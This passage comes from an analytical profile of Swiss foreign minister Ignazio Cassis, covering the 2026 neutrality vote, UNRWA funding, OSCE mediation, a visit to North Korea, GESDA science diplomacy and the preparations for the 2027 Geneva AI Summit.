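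As president, he also made many other trips, including to Japan, Niger and the Vatican. In October he became the first Swiss president in more than thirty years to visit the Council of Europe in Strasbourg.

### The neutrality vote of 2026

The argument over sanctions led to a popular initiative. In October 2022 Pro Schweiz, a new national-conservative group supported by Blocher, began a campaign to write "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. It submitted 129,806 valid signatures in 2024. The initiative would have allowed Switzerland to cooperate with a military alliance only if Switzerland was under attack or about to be. It would also have barred Switzerland from joining sanctions against a state at war unless the UN had adopted them, though Switzerland could still have stopped others from using its territory to evade them. This sanctions rule is close to the position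 that Cassis announced on 24 February 2022 and the Federal Council abandoned four days later.

In March 2026 the National Council rejected the initiative by 128 votes to 60, with only the SVP in favour, Swissinfo reported. Parliament also dropped a milder counter-proposal. Cassis welcomed this, although it meant he would have to defend the government's position in a popular vote for the first time since taking office, according to Swissinfo.

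In Basel, a month before the vote, Cassis argued that the initiative would limit Switzerland's freedom to act. He said armies have to prepare and practise cooperation before a crisis, because anyone who looks for the fire hose only once the house is burning comes too late. On sanctions, he wanted the Federal Council to keep weighing international law and Swiss interests in each case. The initiative's supporters held that a more dangerous world called for firmer rules, while Cassis saw the same danger as a reason to oppose them.

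The people and the cantons rejected the initiative on 27 September. According to the FDFA, Cassis said this was "not a vote against neutrality" and that current practice could continue. During the campaign he had argued that Switzerland did not need a "new neutrality". He had wanted to redefine neutrality himself in 2022, but his colleagues had preferred the policy he was now defending. Both times, his aim was to keep as much freedom of action as possible.

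### UNRWA

In 2018, after a visit to Jordan, Cassis said that UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, was "part of the problem" in the Middle East, according to Swissinfo's *‘Maximum discretion’ is a thing of the past*. He argued that by supporting refugee camps for decades, the agency sustained a hope of return that was unrealistic for most of their inhabitants, and that host countries should integrate them instead. Critics objected that UNRWA runs schools and clinics because the conflict remains unsolved, and that closing them would not give anyone a home or a nationality. The Federal Council did not change its policy, and Switzerland continued to fund the agency.

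Switzerland later interrupted its payments to UNRWA twice for other reasons. In July 2019 the FDFA suspended further payments while the UN investigated accusations of mismanagement at the top of the agency, then headed by the Swiss diplomat Pierre Krähenbühl. In January 2024 Israel accused several UNRWA employees of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and Switzerland held back its contribution for the year. Cassis defended the delay, saying the government needed to establish the facts first. Aid organisations and the left replied that no other body could supply Gaza on the same scale, so civilians would suffer for the alleged crimes of a few employees. In May 2024 the Federal Council approved 10 million francs, about half the usual sum, and only for Gaza.

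Waiting for an investigation is easier to defend than his 2018 remark, in which he judged the agency's whole purpose. But that remark made his later caution harder to trust, since anyone who remembered it could suspect he welcomed a reason to stop paying.

### Mediation in 2026

In 2026 Cassis is chairman-in-office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The OSCE decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. He wanted to use the year to prepare the organisation for a possible ceasefire in Ukraine, according to Swissinfo's *Foreign minister wants OSCE to be ready for peace in Ukraine*.

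At the start of February he met Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, in Moscow. Before a round of talks in Geneva, he said that Russia "wants to take a step towards peace", but that the question was on what terms, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss foreign minister ‘cautiously optimistic’ ahead of Geneva Ukraine talks*. Territorial questions and security guarantees for both countries were still unresolved. By September he was talking about getting the peace talks "back on track", according to Swissinfo's *Cassis* (2026), which suggests that his optimism in February was premature.

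He has achieved more in his work on the OSCE itself. On 27 November the members adopted a budget for 2027, the second under Swiss chairmanship after five years without one, according to the FDFA's *Press releases* (2026). He also proposed a package to decide who would chair the organisation from 2027 to 2029. A large majority supported the principle of a three-year solution, but decisions require consensus. He invited the members' ministers to Lugano for 3 and 4 December to discuss European security and the OSCE's ability to act.

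Switzerland has long carried messages between Iran and the United States, which have had no diplomatic relations since 1980. On 18 June Cassis said that Switzerland could play a role in their negotiations, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to play role in Iran-US peace* (2026). Such a role depends on what the two governments want. At the UN in September, he acknowledged a similar limit on diplomacy in general, remarking that little happens in the world without the United States.

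Cassis's most unusual trip was to North Korea, where he arrived on 29 October 2026. Switzerland has helped to monitor the line between the two Koreas since 1953 and has had diplomatic relations with the North since 1974. It opened an office in Pyongyang in 1997 but had to suspend its aid programmes in March 2020, when the North closed its borders during the pandemic. NK News reported in *Swiss diplomats visit North Korea to explore reopening development office* that Swiss diplomats went back in late October 2024 to see whether they could resume work, so the preparations for Cassis's visit had taken at least two years.

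Cassis attended the reopening of the office, now in a new diplomatic format, and discussed security and a renewed political dialogue with the North Korean foreign minister, Choe Son Hui. He was not scheduled to meet the country's leader, Kim Jong-un. Reactions among Swiss foreign policy experts ranged from scepticism to optimism, according to Swissinfo. Hans-Peter Portmann, an FDP politician, thought Swiss mediation made sense but warned against becoming part of a "political farce" like Donald Trump's professed friendship with Kim.

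The political scientist Michael Hermann linked the trip to a longer change in Swiss mediation, which once followed a rule of "maximum discretion" and did not depend on any individual. Since about 2000, foreign ministers have sought more attention for it. Calmy-Rey drew fierce criticism for visiting Tehran in 2008. Publicity is a real drawback in Pyongyang, where the government can use pictures of a Western minister whether or not the visit achieves anything. But the reopened office gives Switzerland a permanent contact that few Western countries have, and this seems a better reason for the trip than any hope of quick mediation. On 23 November, Cassis discussed Korea and Ukraine with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Nanjing.

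### The vice presidency

Alongside these tasks, Cassis has served as vice president, so by custom he would become President of the Confederation again in 2027. The Federal Assembly has not yet voted on this as of 6 December 2026, and custom does not bind it. The 2027 President will chair the government when Switzerland hosts the European Political Community, a summit of the continent's heads of state and government, in Zurich on 15 April, and a global AI summit in Geneva.

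## How science, digital policy and AI entered his portfolio

Cassis had sat on the steering group for the national eHealth strategy, but technology became part of the foreign ministry's work through Geneva. The UN bodies, other international organisations, diplomatic missions and NGOs in the city are known as International Geneva. In 2022 Geneva had 43 international organisations, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland's president touts value of anticipatory science diplomacy* (2022). In 2023 it had about 750 NGOs and permanent missions from 180 states, according to Swissinfo's *Technology governance*.

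The FDFA looks after Switzerland's relations with all of them. Hosting them gives a small country outside the EU influence it could hardly get otherwise, but only while governments have something to negotiate in Geneva. Governments will probably be negotiating rules for new technology for a long time. Such talks already "often take place in Geneva", according to *GESDA Summit 2025* (2025) by the Permanent Mission of Switzerland in Geneva, but New York, Paris and Brussels would like to host them too.

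The ministry calls its answer science diplomacy. The term means using scientific knowledge and cooperation in relations between states, and using diplomacy to agree on rules for new technology. In 2019 the government launched the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that alerts diplomats to expected scientific advances. The news site Geneva Solutions called Cassis one of GESDA's "lead instigators".

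The foreign policy strategy for 2020 to 2023 then made digitalisation a priority, and a separate digital foreign policy strategy for 2021 to 2024 followed in late 2020. When Geneva Solutions asked Cassis about it, he said Swiss research, neutrality and experience as a mediator made Geneva "the ideal hub for promoting the establishment of shared rules", but he did not say which rules.

The FDFA also created the post of special envoy for science diplomacy and gave it to the ambassador Alexandre Fasel. By October 2023 Fasel was state secretary, the ministry's second-in-command, and was calling science diplomacy "one of the main instruments" of Swiss foreign policy for the next four years.

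### How GESDA works

GESDA starts by asking scientists which major breakthroughs are likely within five, ten and 25 years. It publishes the results in an online catalogue called the "radar", which first appeared in 2021 and is updated every year. More than 1,500 scientists had contributed by 2023. Each October, GESDA brings researchers together with diplomats, ministers and companies at a summit in Geneva. It also turns a few topics into projects, which it discusses with the states' missions in the city before looking for partners to carry them out.

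In the 2020 interview, Cassis said this was "not a matter of predicting the future" but of preparing society for it. Asked whether Switzerland wanted a second CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, he replied that GESDA had a different task. CERN does research, while GESDA tries to get other people's research to politicians early.

In a video message to the first summit in 2021, Cassis said that fear of a "new Cold War" over science and technology was a major reason for creating GESDA, according to Keaten's Associated Press report, *Swiss-backed project aims to avert new 'Cold War' in science*. The foundation was supposed to help the whole world benefit from new science, not only rich countries. A public radar may well help poorer countries see what is coming. It is less obvious how it would calm a rivalry between great powers, which could use it to choose which technologies to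 get before their rivals do.

Cassis explained the timing in October 2022, when he spoke at the second summit as President. He argued that diplomacy does not speed up once a problem has arrived: "Once the challenge is there, the opportunity is gone." He wanted people to look for common ground early and then hand the matter to states. His argument is plausible, since governments probably compromise more easily before they have industries to protect, but at that stage they also know least about what needs a rule.

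### From quantum computers to the "geopolitics of knowledge"

The Open Quantum Institute is the best example of the method. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles and could solve some problems that are too hard for ordinary computers. Few countries are likely to own one, so GESDA proposed the institute to give the others access.

In October 2022, a government release stated that GESDA had "announced the creation" of the institute. GESDA's *The President of the Swiss Confederation takes part in the closing session* more cautiously describes it as a proposal, with a feasibility study under way and a launch planned within five years. Ten universities, eight companies and three civil society groups supported the study, and twelve ambassadors to the UN in Geneva gave informal advice before the institute was created.

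Cassis announced the institute's launch on 13 October 2023, a year later rather than five. The organising went well. The institute's importance depends on how useful quantum computers become and whether their owners keep sharing them once they are valuable.

At the October 2025 summit, Cassis spoke of a "new geopolitics of knowledge". *Geopolitics of knowledge* (Cassis, 2025) argues that quantum computing, neurotechnology and synthetic biology are advancing faster than politics can keep up with, while national interests hold back scientific cooperation and science is under attack. Swissinfo's *Swiss foreign minister warns against global tensions over science* pointed out that he did not name Donald Trump.

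Cassis also said that the UN Security Council, under the Swiss presidency in 2024, had recognised the link between scientific progress and peace for the first time. This recognition does not oblige any state to act. He announced a follow-up meeting on quantum computing and promised to take science into the OSCE through work on water, energy and digital security. GESDA was also starting a coalition on brain–computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain directly to a machine.

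### Doubts about its influence

GESDA is cheap by the standards of foreign policy. After a three-year pilot, the federal authorities decided in 2022 to give it 3 million francs a year for ten years. Switzerland's host-state policy cost 122 million francs from 2020 to 2023, or about ten times as much per year. GESDA calls itself a public-private partnership, but its 2022 budget was just over 4 million francs, so the federal contribution would cover most of it.

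Politicians on the left and right criticised the GESDA foundation before it existed. Its president, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, used to run Nestlé, and its vice-president, Patrick Aebischer, sat on Nestlé's board. The Social Democrat Fabian Molina doubted that lifelong managers of multinationals would side with the world's poorest people, though he did not think GESDA defended all of Nestlé's interests. Roland Büchel of the SVP objected that diplomacy is a matter for governments and diplomats, and that taxpayers could save the money.

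In 2022 Cassis said that GESDA was no substitute for the legitimate actors of governance but "a tool at their disposal". This answers Büchel's first point by settling who decides, but it leaves open who chooses the topics. Molina's worry about the leadership is stronger on that question.

It is less clear whether governments use the radar. Johan Rochel, who researches innovation law and ethics at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, told Swissinfo in 2023 that the challenge was to get it to the right people. Martin Müller of GESDA admitted that a staff of twelve could not visit every capital, but thought the message was spreading through the missions in Geneva. Swissinfo asked about twenty missions whether diplomats were coming from their capitals for that year's summit. Only the British and Japanese missions replied, and both said yes. A press office's failure to reply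 proves little, but one would expect more replies if governments considered the summit important.

Leo Eigner of ETH Zurich, the other federal institute of technology, doubted that a ministry could engineer this kind of influence quickly. Darius Farman of the think tank foraus wanted to wait a few more years before judging, and three have now passed. GESDA has more to show than it did then. *The Anticipation Summit* lists a public portal and a training curriculum among its programmes. Attendance has hardly changed, from more than 1,000 in 2022, half of them online, to around 1,000 in 2025. A better test than these activities would be whether governments reached a treaty, or even a national decision, earlier because of the radar. Neither Cassis's 2025 speech nor GESDA's list of programmes includes an example.

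In 2023, GESDA's communications director, Jean-Marc Crevoisier, said, "We all more or less missed the debate on artificial intelligence." He meant this as an argument for anticipation, but it is an awkward one, because GESDA was already four years old and its radar was two. Either the radar had not given enough warning about AI or the people who mattered had not looked at it.

AI was at the centre of the October 2026 summit, partly because of the world summit due in Geneva the following June. According to Südostschweiz's *KI und Geschwindigkeitsrekorde der Wissenschaft auf dem Prüfstand* (2026), Brabeck-Letmathe said that research that once took years now sometimes takes months, weeks or even days. If he is right, forecasting 25 years ahead is much harder than it was in 2019.

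### ICAIN and the money for Geneva

Switzerland's main AI project in science diplomacy is the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which it launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. Its partners include ETH Zurich, EPFL and two supercomputing centres. Fasel explained that May that countries have very unequal access to data, algorithms, computing power and expertise, and that AI will widen the gap if nobody intervenes (Digital Watch, *Welcome remarks*, 2024). ICAIN is supposed to help, for example by giving researchers who have no supercomputers access to them.

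This is more concrete than a radar, because it is clear whether a country has received computing time. But Fasel gave no figures for how much ICAIN would provide, and the amount matters a great deal when the largest companies spend billions on computing.

In July 2025 the FDFA's deputy state secretary stood in for Parmelin at AI for Good, a yearly conference that Switzerland hosts with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. According to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025), he said that the multilateral system was under political and financial strain and that the Federal Council had approved 269 million francs to stabilise and strengthen International Geneva.

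In his speech *Geneva Day*, given in Davos on 20 January 2026, Cassis (2026) made the case for Geneva. He mentioned "an unprecedented support package" for 2025 and 2026, including investment in data infrastructure and digital services. He also presented the government's host-state strategy for 2026 to 2029, which parliament had approved in December. Its four pillars are openness to dialogue, infrastructure, partnerships and the governance of new technologies. Seven years after GESDA's launch, the plan to support Geneva thus included technology as well as buildings and security.

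### Who runs the 2027 AI summit

The Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC), not Cassis, leads the Geneva AI Summit, which will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. DETEC is headed by Albert Rösti, who was president of the SVP when the party helped Cassis into office in 2017. The FDFA supports DETEC, and since August 2026 a delegate of the Federal Council has coordinated the whole project.

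The division of labour was less clear at the start. The best source is *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) by UVEK and EDA (the German abbreviations for DETEC and the FDFA), a set of internal drafts from May and December 2025. According to the drafts, Rösti had signalled Swiss interest at the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and again in Paris in February 2025. The May draft went out in both ministers' names. On 25 June the government told both departments to begin preparations, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025).

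By December the departments were no longer equal. The second draft made DETEC responsible "with support" from the FDFA, and DETEC's Federal Office of Communications ran the project, although staff from both departments led parts of the work. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), a release of 28 January, described the roles the same way.

The drafts do not explain the change. The most likely reasons are practical. Rösti had raised the idea, his communications office had the project team, and DETEC was contributing 2 million francs in cash, while the FDFA offered staff and services worth about 1.4 million.

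The FDFA's contribution was mostly diplomatic. There is no formal procedure for choosing the next host, but the current host has a large say, and other countries also wanted to host in 2027. The FDFA therefore approached India, the 2026 host, at several levels from the autumn of 2025. Switzerland co-chaired working groups for the Indian summit and budgeted 130,000 francs for its own bid, including a stand in Delhi. The bid succeeded, and Parmelin, as President, announced in New Delhi in February 2026 that Geneva would host the next summit, Swissinfo reported.

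On 12 August the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who had headed CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), she is responsible for "overall coordination", while DETEC leads the preparations, working closely with the FDFA and Parmelin's economics department. A second presidency for Cassis would not by itself move the project to his department.

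Many of the reasons for holding the summit concerned the FDFA's own interests. The May draft warned that UN headquarters wanted to move parts of digital policy, including AI governance, from Geneva to New York. Gulf and European states were trying to attract international organisations, and American policy was shrinking those already in Geneva. The two departments also wanted to advertise Swiss AI research, encourage small companies to use AI and present Switzerland as a bridge-builder between rival powers.

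They proposed to save money by inviting ministers rather than heads of government and holding the event close to AI for Good. The drafts put the cost at about 5 million francs, compared with about 43 million for Britain's summit. By August 2026 the estimate for the main event had risen to about 6 million.

Sponsors were to cover about 2 million of the original sum. The government promises that their money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. Yet under the sponsorship terms in the released documents, anyone paying 250,000 francs or more would get a place on a panel in the official programme and two seats at a VIP dinner. A panel seat does not give a sponsor control of the agenda, and the terms may have changed since. But the promise would be easier to believe if the government did not sell places in the official programme.

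### What Cassis has said about AI

Cassis talks a lot about technology but has said little about AI in his main speeches. He did not mention it in the October 2025 address and named it once in the Geneva Day speech, when he said closer links between science and diplomacy were essential "from global health to AI and digital governance". In neither speech did he say how dangerous AI might become or which uses states should forbid.

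The documents he put his name to with Rösti go further. The May 2025 draft lists these risks: an AI race between leading states, unequal access to computing power and data, discriminatory results, opaque decisions and the misuse of sensitive data. It notes that safety risks were the main subject at Bletchley Park, but does not say what Geneva should do about them. It refers to the Geneva Conventions without mentioning autonomous weapons. Officials presumably wrote most of this, so it is better evidence of the two departments' priorities than of Cassis's own thinking.

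In a letter to potential partners, he and Rösti called for "fair, sustainable, human rights-based and effective global governance of AI". They hoped the summit would contribute to international rules but did not propose any.

Rösti has since become the more vocal of the two on the subject. In July 2026 he spoke for Switzerland at the first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva and said that governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Two days later he welcomed international governance of AI provided it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

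A year earlier, the FDFA official speaking for Parmelin had said that the debate was no longer about whether to regulate AI but about how. The two positions are compatible, since minimal rules are still a form of regulation, but they would lead to quite different summits. Cassis did not indicate in his Geneva and Davos speeches which he would prefer.
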